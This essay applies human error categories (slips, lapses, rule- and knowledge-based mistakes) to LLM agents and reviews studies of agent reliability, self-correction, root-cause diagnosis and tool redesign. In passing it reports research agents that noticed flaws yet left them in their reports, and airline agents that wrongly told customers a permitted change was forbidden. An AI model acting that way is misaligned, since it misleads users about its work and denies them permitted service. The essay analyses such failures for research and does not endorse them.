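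Training models to reason has weakened this effect without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 on messages in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Accuracy was 92 per cent when the decoded message was very likely text and 47 per cent when it was very unlikely. The model also wrote more reasoning for the unlikely messages. The same pattern appeared in three other tasks, though o1 often did better than earlier models. A person would probably also find ordinary English easier to decode, because they could guess ahead, so o1 is partly like people in this respect.

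Rare words can also make models less accurate. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when the words get rarer but the grammar stays the same. On one set of passive sentences, the average accuracy of six models fell from 91.4 per cent with common words to 76.2 per cent with the rarest. On another set, accuracy fell by 14.4 points when the researchers asked for a yes or no, but by only 2.7 points when they compared the probabilities that a slightly different group of models gave to the sentences.

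In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), the experimenters inserted examples of two arithmetic tasks into the training data at chosen frequencies, so they did not have to guess how common the tasks were. They trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, and only the larger ones learned the tasks when examples were rare. So what counts as routine depends on the model as well as the data. The effect of frequency could shrink as models grow, though the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones.

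On this view, the running sum is only partly routine for a model. Models have seen a great deal of two-digit addition, but the dictionary is new each time, and nothing in the training text makes a total of −39 more likely than one of −41. Qwen3-32B's poor results are therefore not evidence that models are bad at what is routine *for them*.

### Hard problems and unfamiliar ones

By September 2026 the best models were also very reliable at some of the hardest problems people had set them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of advanced mathematics problems. Vellum, a software company that reproduces OpenAI's table, gives the unrounded score as 97.6 per cent and lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8 per cent.

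Astra did worse on problems that are much easier for people. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which is close to a definition of knowledge-based work. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

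The same model scored 99.9 per cent with a different scaffold. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the other preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the other scaffold even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard one.

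The contrast is sharper for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. TNW reports that it scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold. No leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI's scaffold preserved its reasoning.

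I would expect a model that couldn't reason about unfamiliar situations to fail with either scaffold.

Much of Astra and Sol's difficulty seems to have come from lacking a way to retain what they had already worked out, and the smaller models failed at the same thing in the running sum. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with the mechanics written as logical rules, which is close to Rasmussen's description of knowledge-based behaviour. Astra's failures with the standard scaffold may therefore have been lapses more often than bad reasoning, but the two scaffolds differ in more than one respect, and the scores alone can't confirm this.

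### Whether the human order holds

If "routine" means common in training, agents, like people, seem to be most reliable at routine work. Models do worse when the correct answer is unlikely or the words are rare, and they fail altered versions of puzzles they can solve in the original form. Even Astra's scores with the standard scaffold fit this pattern. Mathematics is hard for people, but models have a great deal of it to learn from, whereas the designers of ARC-AGI-3 meant its games to be new to everyone.

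The order of reliability reverses only if tasks are ranked by how easy people find them. Qwen3-32B without thinking usually fails to add up 15 numbers, which a patient person can do with a pencil, and Sol could prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove but could not finish a simple game. But Rasmussen's levels are based on familiarity, not difficulty, and an unfamiliar game requires knowledge-based reasoning from people too, even if they find it easy. The reversal still matters in practice because users tend to leave agents unsupervised on tasks that look easy to them.

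The order may also hold for agents but be flatter than in people. The top of the human range for knowledge-based errors is almost 100 times the top of the range for skill-based errors. Agent error rates are harder to compare because the tasks differ in length. Astra fails about 2.4 per cent of Tier 4 problems and GPT-5 gets about 0.01 per cent of its additions wrong, which is a larger ratio than in people, but a Tier 4 problem takes many steps and an addition takes one. If a solution took 200 steps that all had to be right, Astra's error rate would be about 0.012 per cent per step, nearly the same as GPT-5's on additions. The 200 is invented, and a different number would change the size of the gap.

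A flatter version of the human order seems the most likely of the three for the best reasoning models, because thinking helps them with routine steps as well as new problems. The evidence is weak, because it comes from studies with different models, scaffolds and units of work, none of which measured one agent at all three levels. A proper test would keep the model and scaffold fixed and count errors per step at all three levels. The experimenters would also control how often each task appeared in training, as in the study that inserted arithmetic tasks, so that they didn't have to rely on human intuition to decide which tasks were routine.

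## Catching and correcting each kind of error

Figures for how well people catch their own errors are also attributed to Reason. *Human Error Types* (2024), an article in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary, gives them as averages with ranges.

| Level | Errors people detect | Range | Errors they detect and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 86% | 75–95% | about 70% |
| Rule-based | 73% | 50–90% | about 50% |
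| Knowledge-based | 70% | 50–80% | about 25% |

People detect the three kinds of error at fairly similar rates, but the rates at which they correct them differ more. On these figures, people correct about 81 per cent of the skill-based errors they notice, 68 per cent of the rule-based ones and only 36 per cent of the knowledge-based ones. Someone who notices that their diagnosis is wrong still has to find the right one, whereas someone who sees that they have switched on the kettle instead of the toaster already knows what to do.

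### Where the human figures come from

SKYbrary doesn't identify the studies or tasks behind the averages. The averages probably come from a few small laboratory experiments in the 1980s, two of which Alexander summarises.

Carl Martin Allwood (1984) had 16 people think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. They noticed 69 per cent of their errors overall. They noticed 87 per cent of their execution errors, which resemble slips, but only 52 per cent of their errors in choosing a method, which resemble mistakes.

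In the second, Rizzo and colleagues (1987) had 16 people find and combine items in a computer database. Their participants made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097. The share they missed depended on the task:

| Task | Slips and lapses missed | Rule-based mistakes missed | Knowledge-based mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity varied between sessions | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| New item each session, same record | 5% | 6% | 32% |

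People missed all three kinds of error about equally often on the first task, so the human ranking is less secure than it looks from the averages.

The experiments better support the usual explanation for the ranking, which is that a slip conflicts with the person's intention and a mistake does not. On Rizzo's first task, people recognised 72 per cent of their slips and lapses directly, but only 15 per cent of their knowledge-based mistakes. They caught another 57 per cent of those mistakes because something about the outcome looked odd.

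Outside the laboratory, people can be much worse at catching their own errors. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander describes, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. More than a third were omitted doses. An omitted dose leaves nothing to see, so lapses can be much harder to catch than slips, even though Reason puts both at the skill-based level.

Alexander also analysed 245 incident reports from airline crews. Air traffic controllers caught over half of the errors. The pilots who had made the errors caught 50 per cent of the knowledge-based ones and only 19 per cent of the skill-based ones, the reverse of the usual order. In one report, a captain cleared to descend to 8,000 feet meant to enter that altitude and entered 3,000. Pilots seldom report slips that they correct at once, so the slips in the database are mostly the ones they missed. (Collections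 of failed agent runs have the same bias.)

### What an agent's environment reports

People catch some errors because something blocks their next step. Abigail Sellen (1990) asked 75 people to record their everyday errors and found that they caught 7.6 per cent this way. Alexander describes a first officer who tried to enter a restriction into the flight computer, which rejected it twice before he realised that he was in the wrong mode.

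Agents often get this kind of help because software rejects a lot of bad input. But it doesn't reject everything, as the earlier examples of the date repair and the meeting with Leo show.

| Error | Type | Response from the environment | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a bracket out of a tool call | Slip, if the agent knows the format | Error message | The message |
| Using a method that the installed library has removed | Rule-based mistake | Error message | The message |
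| Editing utils/timer.py when the plan names utils/time.py | Slip | Success | The plan, or the original test, which still fails |
| Never sending the planned agenda | Lapse | None | The plan or the user's request |
| Subtracting a day from the date | Rule-based mistake | Success, and the test passes | A test with other dates |
| Rewriting the storage code | Knowledge-based mistake | Success, and the agent's own tests may pass | Independent evidence about the stored dates |

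Whether an error is a slip or a mistake doesn't determine how clearly the environment reports it. A respondent to the survey in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) suggested a division that fits better here, between syntactic and semantic failures. Syntactic failures break a required format and tend to surface when software parses, validates or runs the output. Semantic failures have the right form but the wrong content, and can pass through an agent's later steps unnoticed. In the table, the edit to the wrong file is a semantic failure even though it is a slip. Silent failures did the most harm in the sabotaged-tool experiment by Liu, Lin and colleagues.

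When the environment reports success, the agent has to find the error itself or rely on another checker. Slips should be easier to catch than mistakes, since the action contradicts the written plan. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* looks for this contradiction in finished runs. A parser extracts each action and the thought before it, and a language model judges whether the tool matches the intention in that thought. A scaffold could make the same comparison before it runs the call. This check would not catch mistakes, and it would need to raise fewer false alarms than the phrase-matching program in Wang's poker study, whose alarms were mostly false.

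### Self-correction without outside help

The first experiments on self-correction used question-answering tasks rather than agent tasks. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues pointed out that some encouraging earlier results had depended on telling the model when its answer was wrong. When they asked models to review their answers without being told this, the answers tended to get worse. GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two.

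Gladys Tyen and colleagues tested finding an error separately from fixing it. They gave models worked solutions and asked for the first wrong step. The best model, GPT-4, found it only about half the time, but models could often repair a solution when told where the error was. People show the opposite pattern with knowledge-based mistakes, noticing most errors but failing to correct them, though the problems they faced were quite different.

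Ken Tsui's study of the *self-correction blind spot* (2025) suggests that whether a model corrects an error depends partly on whose error it is. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own partial answer. Fourteen models without extended reasoning often corrected the user's version but not their own. The average blind-spot rate was 64.5 per cent, where zero would mean correcting both equally often. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models could correct many of these errors but didn't start checking by themselves.

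These are old models, and an agent can also learn from its environment. But more recent work on agents still finds only small gains from self-review. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. They restarted 144 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, each just before the step where people thought it had first gone wrong. The agent finished 13.9 per cent of the tasks when it had only the history of the failed attempt, and 15.3 per cent, or two more tasks, when it also wrote its own diagnosis.

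An agent can also notice an error and leave it in place, as the research agents in the study by Fei and colleagues often did. Asking such an agent to check its work more often would produce more criticism that it could ignore. It needs a scaffold that blocks its report until the flaw is gone.

### Feedback at the root-cause error

A diagnosis from outside helps more. *AgentDebug* looks for the root-cause error, which is the trajectory's earliest error without which the task would not have failed. It first labels possible errors at every step, then picks out the root cause and writes feedback that the agent uses to try again.

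The benchmark has 200 annotated failures, half of them from household tasks. *AgentDebug* beat the strongest alternative by 17 per cent at identifying the right step and by 24 per cent at getting every part of the diagnosis right. Its feedback raised task success by 26 per cent in relative terms, so an agent that had finished half its tasks would now finish 63 per cent. The code repository, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, describes the gain as "up to" 26 per cent, so this may be the best result and not the average.

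A follow-up paper by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, *AgentDebugX*, compared this kind of diagnosis with self-correction more directly. With one rerun, their method repaired 13 of 73 failed research tasks, while the self-correction methods repaired 4 to 6.

The computer-use experiment gives a more detailed picture, because it includes human diagnoses. These are the results for the 144 failed runs:

| Guidance for the new attempt | Tasks finished |
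|---|---|
| History only | 13.9% |
| The agent's own diagnosis | 15.3% |
| Diagnosis by a separate debugging agent | 28.5% |
| Human diagnosis | 31.9% |

The four conditions ranked in the same order in a more tightly controlled version of the experiment, at 12.5, 13.9, 21.5 and 29.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues warn that the conditions in the first version also differed in prompt format, so the quality of the diagnosis may not explain the whole difference in results.

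The debugging agent did nearly as well as people in the first version, although its diagnoses were often wrong by human standards. With each of the three models the researchers tried, it identified the exact step in less than 30 per cent of Claude's failures. Perhaps a roughly correct diagnosis is enough to make the agent try a different approach. Or people and the debugger may have chosen different steps, either of which would have worked.

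Even when a human diagnosed the error, the agent completed the task in only 46 of the 144 runs. It repaired the original error in 75, so 29 of those must have failed for some other reason.

### Scoring a diagnosis by its effect

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid the question of which step people would have chosen. Their agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying compensation for late deliveries. Another model reads a failed run and proposes a single replacement action. The researchers restore the shop to its exact state before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent continue. They do this five times, then five more times with the original action, and compare the results:

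causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

If the agent succeeds in three of five continuations after the replacement action and in none after its own, the repair scores 60 percentage points. Subtracting the second success rate from the first removes successes that the agent would have had just by trying again.

Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model repaired. When the researchers made a strong model correct the last step instead of choosing which step to correct, its score fell by 17.1 points. It therefore matters which step is corrected, as one would expect if the visible failure often results from an earlier error.

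Most of these failures are probably mistakes. The tasks contain outdated policies, memos with misleading titles, and boxes with the wrong production number printed on them but a correct QR code. An agent that trusts the printed number is following a rule that normally works. The researchers strip explanations from the replacement action, so the diagnosing model can't tell the agent what it got wrong and has to choose an action that changes the situation or shows the agent something useful, such as scanning the QR code.

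Occasional slips are largely missing from the test, because Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered from when restarted. An agent that edits the wrong file once in twenty runs needs no diagnosis, because running it again will usually be enough. Retrying does little for failures in general, though, and Canale and Soulis cite another dataset in which reruns without guidance repaired only 6.9 per cent of failures.

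The same benchmark also tests whether a model can catch an error before it does damage. In this version, a supervisor sees each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before the agent carries it out, and can replace one action per run. Nobody tells the supervisor whether the run will fail, and some of the runs would have succeeded without intervention.

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing finished failures but the weakest of five supervisors. It scored 14.5 points lower as a supervisor than when it diagnosed the same runs after they had finished. Part of the gap may come from the rules, since a supervisor can act only at certain steps and is penalized for interrupting. But a model reading a finished run also has the information that something went wrong, which Huang and colleagues removed in 2023. One of the two best supervisors was a small open-weight model, DeepSeek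 V4.1 Flash.

### Recovery rates by error type

No published study appears to give separate recovery rates for agents' slips, rule-based mistakes and knowledge-based mistakes. The gains from *AgentDebug* and the scores from Canale and Soulis combine every kind of error.

The categories in the computer-use study come close to separating slips from mistakes. One, which nearly matches the definition of a slip, covers cases in which the agent knew which operation it wanted but performed it on the wrong target or in the wrong way, such as clicking a nearby button. Another, "task reasoning and control", covers wrong plans, but also forgotten information and actions that contradict the agent's intention. It was the largest category, with 110 of 204 failures from three models. Someone would have to separate the lapses and slips in it from the mistakes before recovery rates for the categories could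 answer the question.

The available evidence supports the prediction that agents will recover best when the environment returns an error, whatever its type, and worst when they take valid actions that follow a wrong plan. Slips that return success should fall in between, because the agent could catch them, but only if something prompts it to compare what it did with what it planned. An experimenter could test this by inserting matched errors of each type into otherwise successful runs and counting how many the agent repairs.

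### Changing the environment

The closest thing to a test of whether each type needs its own remedy comes from Aegis, in which Song and colleagues left the model alone and changed the tools it used. They designed each change for a particular type of failure:

- When an agent opens a patient's records, the tool states how many exist and how many it has returned.
- After an agent changes directory, the reply confirms the new location and lists its contents.
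- A tool that finds products also returns them sorted by price, so the agent doesn't have to sort them.
- The airline's booking tool refuses changes that break the rules, and the reservation lookup states whether a booking can be changed.
- When an agent retrieves customer cases, the environment also calculates their average handling time, because agents usually ask for that next.

The counts below are GPT-4.1's totals across the five kinds of work, on the 150 tasks the researchers studied when they designed the changes.

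| Failure | Nearest human type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not finding necessary information | Mistake | 13 | 2 |
| Losing track of the current directory | Slip or mistake | 3 | 1 |
| Processing tool output wrongly | Slip | 14 | 6 |
| Breaking a domain rule | Undecidable | 4 | 4 |
| Running out of turns or tokens | Undecidable | 12 | 8 |
| Not following the user's instructions | Undecidable | 7 | 11 |
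| Total | | 53 | 32 |

Song and colleagues had no remedy for failures to follow the user's instructions. These rose from 7 to 11, while the failures that did have a remedy fell from 46 to 21. You would expect this if the remedies worked on the failures they targeted, although some of the rise came from runs that had previously failed at an earlier point.

Results from a fine-tuned model were similarly suggestive. The model was already good at the file-handling tasks, and most of its remaining failures there came from not following instructions. The changes raised its average success rate overall but did not improve its performance on those tasks.

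Across three models, the changes raised success rates by an average of 11.8 per cent on the tasks used to design them and 7.0 per cent on new tasks the researchers had set aside. The changes usually saved money too, since agents needed fewer turns. Medical tasks were the exception and cost 29 to 33 per cent more, because agents now read the records they had been missing.

The rule checks were disappointing because the number of rule violations stayed at four, even though the tool refuses forbidden changes. This category also includes cases where the agent wrongly tells a customer that a permitted change is forbidden. Refusing a change can't prevent these errors, because the agent never calls the tool. The hints in the reservation lookup were meant to address them. The numbers are too small to tell whether the checks failed or more runs got far enough for a rule to apply.

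Song and colleagues made all the changes together, so the table can't show which change reduced which failure. Sorting the products, for instance, might both prevent comparison errors and save turns. A proper test would introduce one remedy at a time and measure its effect on every type of failure. If each remedy mainly reduced the type it was designed for, classifying failures would help developers choose remedies. If more information reduced all types equally, a developer could skip the classification and provide more information.

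### Matching the remedy to the error

An example from *ProbeAgent* (2026), a missing output file, illustrates the argument for matching the correction to the error. The agent may have finished its analysis and never exported the result, or it may have tried to write the file and failed. A final check against the list of required outputs would catch either error, but in the first case the agent only has to export the result, while in the second it has to find out why the write failed.

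Combining this evidence with the experiments in earlier sections gives a rough guide to four common remedies.

| Remedy | Errors it should reduce | What researchers have found | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Slips of format, and forbidden actions | Constrained decoding made every call valid; rule violations in Aegis did not fall | Valid calls with wrong contents |
| Clearer tools | Confusions of place or target, slips in processing | Directory errors fell from 3 to 1 and processing errors from 14 to 6 | Bad plans |
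| More reasoning | Slips in long routine tasks, knowledge-based mistakes | It removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models, but often made altered puzzles harder | Familiar solutions that the model talks itself into |
| Better information | Mistakes caused by missing facts | Failures to find information fell from 13 to 2 | Wrong conclusions from the right facts |

More reasoning is the remedy most likely to backfire when used on the wrong kind of error, because a model that reasons longer has more chances to explain away the fact that should have made it stop.

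Written advice can also make agents perform worse. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had agents learn lessons from their failures and found that a lesson kept permanently in the agent's input misleads the agent when the failure it describes is absent. Showing agents the whole collection of lessons lowered their performance even when they could still look up the relevant ones. In Reason's terms, a lesson meant to correct one mistake had become a strong rule that the agent applied where it didn't fit. *Sentry* instead keeps the lessons outside the agent's input and retrieves the matching ones only after a monitor detects a failure. The system saves a new lesson only if it judges that the agent recovered.

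This approach depends on recognising the failure correctly, and models are not yet good at that. In the computer-use study, debugging models chose the right one of five broad categories for 44 to 61 per cent of Claude's failures. Always answering "task reasoning and control" would have been right for 54 per cent of the full set. Validation and clearer tools avoid this difficulty because they apply to every run, so nobody has to diagnose an error first.
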